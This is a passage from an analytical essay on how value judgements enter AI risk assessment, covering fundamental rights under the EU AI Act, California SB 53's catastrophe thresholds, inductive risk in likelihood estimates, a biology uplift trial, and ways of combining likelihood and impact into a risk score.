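Choosing a stand-in is harder when people disagree about what it should stand for. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) use the term "normative ambiguity" for disagreement among those who regulate a risk over which values, concepts and priorities should apply. They consider it a serious problem for the EU's AI Act, which protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. An assessor has to decide what a right requires before rating the impact on it.

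The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights calls human dignity inviolable. German lawyers often interpret dignity through the "object formula", which forbids treating a person as a mere object for other people's purposes. The triage tool ranks a patient by comparing her with statistics about other patients. If nobody looks at her before the ranking takes effect, one assessor might conclude that the hospital has treated her as an object. Another might reply that a nurse also relies on statistics about other people when worrying more about chest pain in a patient of 60 than in one of 20.

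Orwat and colleagues accept that people also treat one another as numbers, but say fully automated decisions differ because they tend to leave out any further information about the person. They cite a Finnish tribunal that objected to a lender judging an applicant's creditworthiness from data about others. They also admit that nobody has yet developed the idea of dignity far enough to give risk assessors usable criteria. So two assessors could agree on every fact about the triage tool, and one could still rate its impact on dignity as nil while the other rated it as unacceptable.

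Privacy seems easier, because computer scientists have ways of measuring it. One is k-anonymity. A set of records is k-anonymous if every person in it shares their identifying details with at least k − 1 others. Suppose the hospital wants to send old triage records to the tool's vendor. It removes the names but keeps each patient's age band, sex and district, and it sets k at 5. A man who knows that his neighbour is a woman in her sixties can then narrow the search to five or more records, but he cannot tell which is hers. (If all of them show a heart attack, he has learned her diagnosis anyway, so the measure has gaps even as a test of secrecy.)

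Orwat and colleagues argue that such metrics rest on a narrow understanding of privacy as anonymity, secrecy or confidentiality. German law also includes a right to "informational self-determination", which the Federal Constitutional Court set out in a 1983 ruling on the census. Many lawyers take it to mean that people should control what happens to their data. On that view, the main question is whether the patients agreed to let the vendor have their records, which k does not measure. Others stress that people need room to form their own identity and act without inhibition. They would ask whether anyone now avoids the emergency department because they do not know where their records will go. Raising k from 5 to 50 might not reassure such a person.

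A hospital that uses k as its measure of privacy has therefore adopted one theory of what privacy is for. A defender of the metric could say that it was only meant to measure anonymity, and that a regulator can check it more easily than people's freedom to form an identity. Orwat and colleagues agree that numbers make inspection and monitoring easier. The hospital could keep the metric and record consent and patients' fears separately. But if its form has only one line for privacy, staff will be tempted to enter k because they can calculate it.

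### Wrongs without measurable harm

Suppose a nurse looks up a former partner's medical record out of curiosity. The nurse tells nobody and does nothing with the information, and the former partner never finds out. Most people would say the nurse has wronged him, although his health, income and mood are unaffected. A check for damage would find none. The hospital could count the violation itself as a harm, but it would then need another way to judge its severity.

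Orwat and colleagues object to putting such violations on a numerical scale for several reasons. A scale suggests that people can give up a right by degrees, whereas the law allows exceptions only in narrow circumstances. Many rights also have no common unit, so nobody can say how much lost freedom equals how much lost dignity. Someone who thinks of rights as limits on what others may do will object to adding up benefits and violations at all. If the hospital adds up shorter waits for a thousand patients and subtracts one patient's violated right, it has already assumed that enough convenience can outweigh a violation.

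They further argue that accepting a risk to the rights of a certain percentage of people denies those people's equal moral worth. This seems too strong. Every criminal court convicts some innocent people, and citizens who accept the courts do not usually think the wrongly convicted are worth less than anyone else. The charge is more plausible when officials know in advance which group will bear the errors.

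People who assess the severity of rights interference can answer that courts have long done so without measuring damage. Courts usually apply a proportionality test, which Orwat and colleagues set out. Suppose the triage tool reads each patient's psychiatric history. A court would ask whether the law permits this, whether it serves a legitimate aim, such as treating urgent cases sooner, and whether the tool could do as well with vital signs alone. If it could, the intrusion is unnecessary, and the court rules against the hospital without having to put a number on privacy. Otherwise, the court considers whether the gain justifies the intrusion and whether the core of the right survives.

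The German legal theorist Robert Alexy argued that courts can usually grade an interference as light, moderate or serious. In one of his examples, requiring tobacco companies to print health warnings interferes lightly with their freedom to do business, while banning tobacco would interfere seriously. Under the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, which Facebook's consultants followed, severity similarly depends on how grave an impact is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right. Few people would dispute that, by these standards, it is worse for the nurse to read a psychiatric history than an address.

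These replies show that people can grade violations of a right. The replies do not provide a scale that also covers heart attacks, because the hospital could know that one intrusion is worse than another and still not know how many intrusions are as bad as a death. Some rights, such as human dignity, are not supposed to be weighed at all. Orwat and colleagues think the proportionality test might be useful in risk regulation, but they worry about who will apply it. Such decisions normally belong to legislatures and the highest courts, but in practice the AI Act leaves many of them to the companies that build and use the systems.

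### The order to revise NIST's framework

In July 2025 the US government intervened in which harms organisations should look for. In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House told NIST to remove mentions of misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its AI framework. The 2023 framework lists sustainability among the core concepts of responsible AI and warns of "inequitable" outcomes. It also includes a category calling for organisations to prioritise diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in their workforce.

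The administration presents the change as removing ideology. The plan calls for government to buy AI that reflects "truth rather than social engineering agendas", from developers whose models are objective and free from "top-down ideological bias". David Sacks, who then led the administration's AI work, took the same view of state laws against algorithmic discrimination. Smith quotes him as calling them "ideological meddling". Rinkerman, writing for a centre at George Mason University, supports the effort to remove bias and falsity from government systems, and gives the example of Google's Gemini, which altered historical images to promote diversity. The images may have been harmless, but similar distortions could injure people if officials relied on them to make decisions.

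Smith agrees that Gemini's Black George Washington was a bad intervention, but argues that the administration has an ideology of its own. She mainly criticizes the legislative recommendations it published in March 2026, which left out algorithmic bias, transparency, environmental effects and the privacy of adults. She thinks they reflect a belief that properly designed AI yields neutral truth, so that any attempt to correct its results looks like political interference. The healthcare algorithm is a good test of that belief because it shows that accuracy does not settle what a system ought to predict. Even if its cost data had been perfectly accurate and its predictions of cost excellent, it would still have sent too little help to sick Black patients.

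The administration has a reasonable objection to the 2023 text, because equity and sustainability are contested aims and the framework nudges organisations that follow it towards them. But removing them also affects what people look for. A hospital that uses the framework to help list its own harms is less likely to record the spread of false medical advice if nothing in the framework suggests it. The plan also links its instructions to freedom of speech, a respectable value but a contested one when it conflicts with preventing harm.

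The revision's effect will depend on how NIST carries it out. NIST could delete every mention of climate change and still list the environment and the planet among the things AI can harm. The framework is also voluntary, so a hospital could still count misinformation or emissions as harms whatever NIST deletes.

When the plan came out, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, said all its actions could be completed in six months to a year, FedScoop reported. In August 2026, more than a year later, NIST's notice still described a revised version as "in progress".

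### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Some laws include deaths, injuries and financial damage in the same definition. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), which covers developers of the most capable AI models, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of a listed kind, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The bill became law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025) and took effect at the start of 2026.

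Crossing the threshold does not make a model illegal, but large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, according to the forum summary *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. This requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

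Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million per casualty. An earlier version of the bill, which a committee of the California State Assembly analysed, set the thresholds at 100 people and the same $1 billion, or $10 million per person. The legislators doubled the implied amount per person when they lowered the first threshold from 100 to 50.

US agencies have an official figure to compare this with, the value of a statistical life. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental guidance* (2021) bases it on what people are willing to pay to reduce a risk of death. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from a faulty road barrier, so on average one will die. If each would pay $96 to remove the danger, together they would pay $9.6 million to prevent one expected death. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) used this figure.

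Official values have risen since. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that 2024 guidance from the Consumer Product Safety Commission valued the life of someone under 18 at up to about $26 million, twice the value for an adult. This implies an adult value of about $13 million. At that rate, preventing 50 deaths is worth $650 million, and California's $20 million per casualty is roughly one and a half times the official value.

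The gap is much wider for injuries. SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death, whereas US road-safety officials count it as a fraction of one. In their table *Value of Statistical Life 2009 Dollars*, an injury at level 3 of a standard medical scale, the level usually labelled "serious", counts as 0.08 of a death, and one at level 5 as 0.67. At those rates, 50 people with level 3 injuries amount to about four deaths. If each death counts as $13 million, this comes to around $53 million, far below the $1 billion that SB 53 places beside them. (The comparison is rough, because the California law may not mean the same thing by "serious injury".)

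SB 53's thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion in property damage group together outcomes that are bad enough to call for the same response. They don't imply that California values a life at $20 million. An incident that kills 51 people and one that kills 50,000 both cross the threshold, but that doesn't mean the legislature considers them equally bad. If the law contained an exchange rate, a developer could also add the two kinds of loss together. An incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would then be well over the limit, at 80% of one threshold plus 90% of the other, but under SB 53 it crosses neither threshold.

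The value of a statistical life works as an exchange rate because agencies use it to weigh deaths prevented against the cost of a rule. But it measures what people will pay to avoid small risks, and few would accept $13 million in return for certain death. It also rises with income. *Guidance on the Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (Putnam and Coes, 2021) describes yearly adjustments for changes in prices and real incomes, but nobody thinks people gain moral worth when their wages rise. The value can also change when a death is just as bad as before. In February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission returned to one value for all ages, partly to reduce the risk of lawsuits against its rules, and so halved the value of saving a child in its calculations.

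The threshold does not put a price on a life, but it still contains choices. The legislature decided to count deaths, serious injuries and property damage, and only when they came from one incident. Sixty deaths in sixty separate accidents would not qualify. If a model exposed the medical records of everyone in California, that would not qualify either, unless the exposure also led to enough injuries or property damage.

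## Can likelihoods be estimated without value judgements?

People rate severity by what they think is worth protecting, so anyone hoping for a neutral risk assessment might put more trust in the likelihood estimates. Likelihood looks like a question of fact, because whether the triage tool misranks one patient in 4,000 doesn't depend on what the hospital's staff value.

In *Risk and Rationality*, Shrader-Frechette (1991) says that the engineers Chauncey Starr and Christopher Whipple thought calculating the probabilities of harms was completely objective, and she calls them "naive positivists". She also rejects the opposite view, which she attributes to the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, that risks are social constructs and no response to them is more correct than another. She holds that science can be objective in several important senses, although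 value judgements enter every stage of a risk assessment, including the estimates.

The best-known argument for value judgements in science starts from the observation that evidence rarely settles a question completely, so somebody has to decide when there is enough. The argument does not depend on any doubt about facts.

### The argument from inductive risk

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argues that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Because no evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argues that how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, "in the typically ethical sense". For example, people need stronger evidence to accept that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than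 to accept that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

Rudner thought this argument stronger than the usual ones, which are that scientists choose which problems to study and that they have prejudices. A defender of neutral science can reply that choosing a problem comes before the science begins, and that prejudice is a fault scientists should try to correct. It is harder to argue that deciding whether the evidence is sufficient lies outside science. Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project physicists had required for the hypothesis that their first bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

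The philosopher Carl Hempel later introduced the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim, together with the consequences of that error. If the hospital wrongly accepts the claim that the triage tool misranks at most one patient in 10,000, patients will come to harm. If it wrongly rejects the claim, they will lose a tool that would have helped them. The staff can make one mistake less likely by changing how much evidence they demand, but this makes the other more likely.

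### When is 5% too much?

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey disagreed with Rudner but set out a rule that is suitable here. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he wrote that a rational person uses their own degrees of belief as probabilities and picks the action with the best expected result. When the results are losses, this is the action with the lowest expected loss.

Suppose an assessor must call an AI model safe or unsafe. A false alarm, which means calling a safe model unsafe, costs F. A missed danger, which means calling a dangerous model safe, costs M. Correct answers cost nothing. If the probability that the model is dangerous is p, then

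expected loss of calling it safe = pM

expected loss of calling it unsafe = (1 − p)F

Calling the model safe is the better choice when pM is less than (1 − p)F. Rearranging gives p(F + M) < F, and therefore

p < F/(F + M)

Suppose two assessors read the same evidence and agree that the probability of danger is 5%. One thinks a missed danger would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Her cut-off is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, so she calls the model unsafe. The other thinks it would be nine times as bad. His cut-off is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, so he calls the same model safe.

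Only the ratio of the two costs affects the answer, so the assessors do not need to put a price on a life. But they must decide whose costs to include. A company that bears the whole cost of a false alarm, in delay and lost sales, but only a tenth of the cost of a missed danger would treat M = 99 as M = 9.9. The cut-off then rises from 1% to about 9%, and a 5% probability of danger no longer prevents the model from passing. The company could reach this result honestly, by assessing the risk to itself.

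### One set of rats, three results

Rudner focused on the moment when a scientist accepts a hypothesis. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2000) finds similar decisions much earlier in the research. She traces them through laboratory studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer.

Researchers first have to decide how large a difference in cancer rates between dosed and undosed rats to count as real, because some rats develop cancer without any dioxin. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but more missed effects. False alarms tend to lead to overregulation, which costs industry money, while missed effects tend to lead to underregulation, which damages public health. Using more rats would reduce both errors, but a two-year study with 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

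The next decision was how to classify tissue under the microscope. In 1978 a team at Dow Chemical led by Richard Kociba published a study that became central to the regulation of dioxins. Pathologists have classified its slides of female rats' livers at least three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 for the paper industry. The number of rats with tumours changed each time, although nobody repeated the experiment. The seven pathologists who examined the slides in 1990 had new criteria meant to make classification clearer, but they still disagreed. They settled the matter by majority vote, and four votes out of seven were reported as a consensus. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after the 1990 result.

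A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless will raise few false alarms but miss some cancers, while calling them all malignant will miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms. Researchers often hide from the pathologist which animals received the chemical, so that any bias affects both groups alike. That could not fully work here, because the higher doses had visibly damaged the rats' livers, and most of the doubtful growths were in those rats.

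Finally, the researchers had to interpret the figures. Rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than undosed rats. This might mean that dioxin is harmless below some threshold, or that 50 rats at each dose were too few to reveal the harm. If the lowest dose gave cancer to one extra rat in 100, there would still be about a 60% chance (0.99^50) that none of the 50 got cancer from it, and regulators worry about much smaller risks than that. Inferring a safe threshold from this study may therefore be a mistake.

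The board sees only the triage tool's final error rate, which also depends on how doctors classify doubtful cases. Doctors reviewing 100,000 old cases might find 25 clear misrankings and 15 that they could classify either way. The error rate is one in 4,000 if they leave out the doubtful cases and one in 2,500 if they count them as errors. The higher rate would wipe out the tool's apparent advantage over nurses working alone, unless the doctors also counted the nurses' doubtful cases as errors.

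Douglas thinks values should help decide how much evidence is enough, but should not count as evidence themselves. A pathologist who sees a tumour because she wants stricter rules is doing bad science. This distinction is sensible, but it may be hard to enforce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes a scientist who dreads the consequences of wrongly accepting a hypothesis and so picks a statistical model that will probably count against it. The scientist might be reasonably cautious, or might have decided the answer in advance.

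### Can scientists leave the decision to others?

Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. He imagines a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. Nothing in the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" indicates whether doctors will give the vaccine to children or vets will give it to pet monkeys. The same probability might be high enough for monkeys but too low for children. A scientist who simply accepts the hypothesis has therefore made a decision without knowing what is at stake, whereas both the doctor and the vet can use a probability.

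Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that to report a probability of 5% is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, so the scientist must still decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept it. A forecaster can't be sure that it will rain, and on this view she can't be sure that the chance of rain is 30% either. A defender of Jeffrey could answer that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a statement about it. When the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, she is expressing how confident she is, and she doesn't first need to have proved anything about her confidence.

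Jeffrey seems to have the stronger argument, but it applies less well to Douglas's examples. The doctors can give the board a probability instead of a verdict, and the board can apply its own F and M. However, the doctors have to classify the doubtful cases before they can calculate that probability. They could report both rates, one in 4,000 and one in 2,500, and perhaps they should, but a real assessment contains hundreds of such choices and nobody reports them all.

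The philosopher Isaac Levi offered a different defence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that people who become scientists commit themselves to their profession's standards of inference, such as the 5% rule for statistical significance. A scientist who follows the rule does not have to consult her own values about each result. This protects the public from the quirks of individual scientists, but it moves the value judgement to whoever set the standard. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual significance levels.

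Many of the standards do not exist yet for AI. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, and EU law forbids regulators from imposing burdens disproportionate to the benefit. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) found no established method for deciding how much evaluation is proportionate. It compares three ways of testing whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and gives the model strong hints, so a model's failure is reassuring, but its success shows little. BountyBench is more realistic and takes more work to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to cost the most.

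Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to demanding ones until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. They write that choosing the balance between cost and confidence requires a "scientifically grounded normative judgment". An evaluator who stops after the cheap test accepts a greater chance of missing a danger in return for saving the developer money. Levi's scientist could follow the norms of her profession only if the profession had agreed on when to stop testing.

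### Hedging and likelihood bands

The philosopher Gregor Betz offers a third defence, arguing that scientists can largely avoid value judgements by expressing their uncertainty carefully. When the evidence doesn't support a precise probability, they can give a range, say that an outcome is possible, or state what follows from an assumption without endorsing it. For example, the doctors could say that the tool misranks about one patient in 2,500 if the doubtful cases count as errors, without deciding whether they do.

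Betz's advice is good, and it answers more of Douglas's argument than Jeffrey's proposal does, because scientists can hedge about classifications as well as conclusions. But hedged claims can be too vague to use. A report that the tool misranks somewhere between one patient in 100 and one in 100,000 may be correct but useless to the board. Someone still has to decide how much risk of error to accept for a more precise estimate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Betz's proposal also leaves aside the value judgements that scientists make at earlier stages of their research.

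Risk management forms often make this kind of hedging impossible. The philosopher Katie Steele concedes that critics were right to fault Rudner's original argument, but *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends his conclusion for people who advise policymakers. Advisers usually have to report their beliefs in a format that someone else has chosen. If the format is less precise than the belief, they have to choose which way to err.

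Suppose the hospital's form defines "rare" as a probability below 5% and "unlikely" as 5% to 20%. An analyst thinks the chance of a serious software fault this year is somewhere between 3% and 8%. The form has no box for that range. Ticking "rare" may lead the committee to overlook a danger, while ticking "unlikely" may lead it to spend money on a problem that is not there. Her evidence does not determine which box to tick, so she has to consider which mistake would be worse. She may do this without noticing, or she may copy whatever the last analyst did.

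Steele's argument is strongest where the bands are wide and the adviser can't add comments. The argument would be much weaker if the form asked for a range and a sentence of explanation, but many organisations like bands because they save people from reading explanations.

### A trial with 153 novices

The choice between errors matters more when the evidence concerns dangerous biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI chatbots help inexperienced people do the kind of laboratory work that could be misused. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The main measure was how many completed a core set of tasks.

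Four of the novices with AI (5.2%) completed the set, compared with five of those without it (6.6%). The difference was not close to statistically significant (P = 0.759), and chance alone would often produce a gap at least this large. With so few successes, the result is compatible with quite different effects, so recording it as "AI gives novices no help" would overstate the evidence. A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95% interval for the effect of AI from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. At the upper end, AI would have doubled the completion rate.

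The results for individual tasks are similarly uncertain. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). That just misses the usual 5% standard for significance, but a researcher who had chosen a 10% standard would have called it significant. Still, one near miss among five tasks is not very surprising. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they devised after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

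The trial therefore gives good evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase. It cannot exclude a doubling. If one treats the pooled estimate as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability that AI at least doubles a novice's success on a typical task is roughly 13%. Now apply the rule to someone who regards a doubling as dangerous. If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 10%, and the models count as unsafe. If it is four times as bad, the cut-off is 20%, and they count as safe. (The choice of a doubling as the danger point is itself open to argument. Few people would worry about a 5% improvement.)

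The conclusion depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. Under a conventional test, the evidence must show that AI helps, and the trial's evidence does not. A regulator could instead ask the developer to show that any help falls short of a doubling, as drug regulators sometimes ask a company to show that a new medicine is not much worse than an old one. The same data would fail that test, because the interval extends past 2. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

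### Observed or expected

A safety policy can also set in advance how much evidence is enough. The AI developer Anthropic has a threshold that applies if the company either observes AI greatly speeding up AI development or expects it to do so. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

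Five days earlier, the evaluator METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, written with access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also judged that a risk report Anthropic published in August had understated the acceleration.

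The two statements do not strictly contradict each other. METR estimated a rate of improvement on one kind of task and gave a probable cause, while Anthropic was explaining which part of its own threshold it had met. But the difference between "probably" and "observed" is the kind that inductive risk describes. Suppose the evidence made it 70% likely that AI had already produced the speed-up. Someone who requires 95% confidence before calling something observed would say the speed-up had not been observed, while someone who requires only more than 50% would say it had.

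Anthropic's policy treats expected acceleration as sufficient reason for safeguards, which makes false alarms more likely and missed dangers less likely. Waiting to observe the acceleration would provide firmer evidence, but possibly only after the safeguards were needed. The policy also lets the company take the precaution without settling how much acceleration has already occurred. Outsiders would like to know this but cannot easily find out, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. Withholding evidence for this reason is also a judgement about which consequences would be worse.

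### Values and plain mistakes

Disagreements about likelihood need not be disagreements about values. Between 1998 and 2001 the EU funded an exercise called ASSURANCE, in which seven teams of risk analysts from different European countries independently assessed the same ammonia storage plant. The final report, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002), describes frequency estimates that differed by several orders of magnitude for some accidents, where three orders of magnitude is the difference between once in a thousand years and once in a million years.

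The teams used different data on how often equipment fails, different models and different assumptions about the plant. Some of these choices may have reflected how cautious a team wanted to be. One could find out by asking each team for its best estimate and, separately, for a figure it would be comfortable using to protect the neighbours. If the best estimates still differ a thousandfold, most of the gap is not due to caution, and at most one team can be close to the truth. In the earlier example, raising M from 9 to 99 lowered the cut-off tenfold. A thousandfold error in the probability would have a much larger effect than that difference in values.

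An error of this kind affected sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. In 1986 rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on their hills. Officials at first played down the danger, then banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected area. They said the ban would last about three weeks, but the last restrictions in the region did not end until 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and described the affair in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992).

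The scientists had expected the soil to lock up the caesium and stop it passing into the grass, as happens in clay. But much of the Cumbrian upland is acid peat, where caesium remains available to plants, so the sheep kept eating it. The prediction was wrong regardless of anyone's values, and two people with opposite views on nuclear power should have agreed on that once they knew about the soil.

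The scientists made value judgements in how they handled what they did not know. They announced the three weeks more confidently than the evidence justified, and the mistake harmed farmers who were deciding when to sell their lambs. They also made little use of what the farmers knew. When scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test whether a mineral would reduce contamination, farmers warned that hill sheep do not thrive when penned in, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment. The farmers had relevant information as well as a different culture from the scientists, though Wynne's study is sometimes read as showing only the cultural difference.

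Treating a mistake as a difference in values excuses careless assessors too easily. The opposite confusion is to present a value judgement as a finding. In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995), Wendy Wagner argues that US agencies had good reasons to do this. Courts and the public were more likely to accept a limit on a chemical if it seemed to follow from the science, and officials who admitted to making a policy choice had to defend it. An analyst who ticks "rare" because the board wants to buy the triage tool has a similar incentive, since the rating looks like a measurement and she won't have to defend the purchase.

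### Sixty-four factors

*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) proposes reducing the room for such judgements. It extends the White House's demand for objective AI, which concerns the models themselves, to the way organisations assess risk. People tend to underestimate risks, stick to their first guess and give too much weight to incidents they remember easily, and a team with a deadline has a further reason to be optimistic.

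Murphy and Matthews's method replaces the question "how likely is this?" with a list of 64 factors that assessors can check against evidence. Likelihood factors include the quality of the source data, the complexity of the model and how often bias incidents have occurred. Impact factors include the sensitivity of the data and how hard a failure would be to fix. As a rule of thumb, each rating starts at 1 and rises one level for every relevant factor, up to a maximum of 5. For the exposure of sensitive data, they count three impact factors (many users, very sensitive data and very valuable data), which gives a rating of at least 4.

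A list like this could remove some faults. An analyst who has to check whether anyone tested the triage tool on elderly patients is less likely to forget the question, and a manager who doubts the rating can look up the evidence for it. Analysts might also disagree less often. If the seven ASSURANCE teams had needed to state their assumptions in a common form, they would at least have seen sooner where they differed.

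The resulting rating is still not a probability. A tool with three relevant likelihood factors scores 4 whether it misranks one patient in 400 or one in 40,000. Under the rule of thumb, thin documentation raises the likelihood rating as much as poor source data does, although Murphy and Matthews allow assessors to adjust the weights. Four factors give the top rating, so a fifth and sixth make no difference. Whoever writes the list also affects the result, because a kind of harm with many listed factors will reach a high rating more easily than one with few.

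Their suggested formula for the final score makes a larger assumption, that controls can remove a risk entirely. It multiplies likelihood by impact and then by (1 − control effectiveness/5), where assessors rate the effectiveness of the controls from 1 to 5. A rating of 5 makes the risk score zero, even for a system with the highest likelihood and impact. A hospital could therefore give the triage tool a score of zero if it trusted its nurses to overrule every bad ranking.

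Murphy and Matthews want to remove only unnecessary subjectivity, and consider removing all of it neither possible nor desirable. They acknowledge that organisations have yet to test whether the method leads to better decisions. The method might well make assessors more consistent with one another. But an analyst unsure whether the data are "very sensitive" has the same problem as the one hesitating between "rare" and "unlikely". She has to choose which mistake she would rather make, and with this method she may have to make that choice 64 times.

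### When there is no probability to report

The assessors discussed so far had a probability, or at least a range, to argue about. Andrew Stirling, who studies science policy, argues in *Keep It Complex* (2010) that experts often have neither. Stirling distinguishes four conditions, based on how well people know the possible outcomes and how well they know the probabilities.

| | Probabilities well founded | Probabilities poorly founded |
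|---|---|---|
| **Outcomes well understood** | Risk | Uncertainty |
| **Outcomes disputed or poorly understood** | Ambiguity | Ignorance |

The triage tool's errors among adults count as "risk" in this narrow sense once the hospital has records for 100,000 adults. A break-in by criminals who scramble the tool's rankings is a case of uncertainty, because the staff can describe the outcome but past break-ins at other hospitals provide little basis for estimating how likely one is here.

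Ambiguity is a disagreement about the outcomes themselves. Everyone may accept that the tool will shorten the average wait and make more errors with elderly patients, but still dispute whether this is an improvement, and better estimates would not settle the dispute. Under ignorance, people do not know what to ask. When manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, no assessment could have included damage to the ozone layer, because nobody knew the chemicals could cause it.

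Stirling complains that institutions press experts to treat all four conditions as risk, because politicians and managers find a single figure easier to use and defend. He recommends other methods of advice for the three conditions other than risk. Sometimes a rough figure is better than none. A hospital that refused to guess at the chance of a break-in might never prepare for one. But a figure can also hide how little anyone knows and change the decision.

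Jeffrey's paper includes an example of how value judgements can enter likelihood estimates. Many statisticians of his day believed that people often have no reasonable grounds for assigning a probability at all. For such cases, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Jeffrey calls this a counsel of "extreme conservatism or pessimism", and people differ in how cautious they want to be when probabilities are unknown. The assessor who assigns a loss of 1 to a false alarm and 9 to a missed danger calls the model safe if he enters the probability of danger as 5%. If he enters it as unknown and follows Wald, he compares a worst loss of 9 for calling the model safe with a worst loss of 1 for calling it unsafe, so he calls the same model unsafe.

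## Does combining likelihood and impact into one score take a side?

A hospital with forty risks on its list cannot deal with them all at once, so the staff usually combine each risk's likelihood and impact into one score and start with the highest. Because there is more than one way to combine them, people who agree on every likelihood and impact can still disagree about which risks to deal with first.

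Suppose a million people use an AI chatbot that tells them whether their symptoms need a doctor. The developer can choose between three designs that are equally useful but fail in different ways. With design A, bad advice kills exactly ten random users a year. With design B, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a fault that kills 5,000 random users, and otherwise nobody dies. Design C is safe for almost everyone but gives poor advice about one rare illness. The developer could name the 200 users who have it, and each of them has an independent 1% risk of dying each year.

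The table compares the designs by three rules. (Individual risk is the added probability of harm that a hazard imposes on one person.)

| Rule | A | B | C | Best design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 10 | 5 | 2 | C |
| Deaths in the worst case | 10 | 5,000 | 200 | A |
| Highest individual risk | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 100 | B |

Each design is the best by one rule and the worst by another, even though nobody disputes the figures. People who want the fewest deaths on average would choose C, those who want to rule out a disaster would choose A, and those who want nobody to face a high risk would choose B.

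### What ranking by expected loss assumes

A developer who ranks the designs by expected deaths treats each additional death as equally bad, so 5,000 deaths count as 500 times as bad as ten. One argument for this is that each victim loses a life however many others die. But 5,000 deaths at once could overwhelm hospitals and scare people away from medical software that would have helped them. Even without such effects, some people think 5,000 deaths in one disaster are worse than 5,000 separate deaths.

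The developer has also assumed that it does not matter who faces the danger, and has treated B's 1-in-1,000 figure the same whether it comes from decades of records or a guess in a meeting.

Ranking by expected loss also gives great weight to tiny chances of enormous losses. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth has an expected loss of eight deaths, so it ranks worse than design B. Some people find this absurd and would ignore a chance that small. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that both attitudes have unwelcome consequences. "Timid" views, which limit how far the size of an outcome can make up for its improbability, tend to require extreme risk aversion. They can also make a choice depend on events in remote parts of space and time that the chooser cannot affect. "Reckless" views accept gambles on such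 tiny chances and face problems when payoffs have no upper limit.

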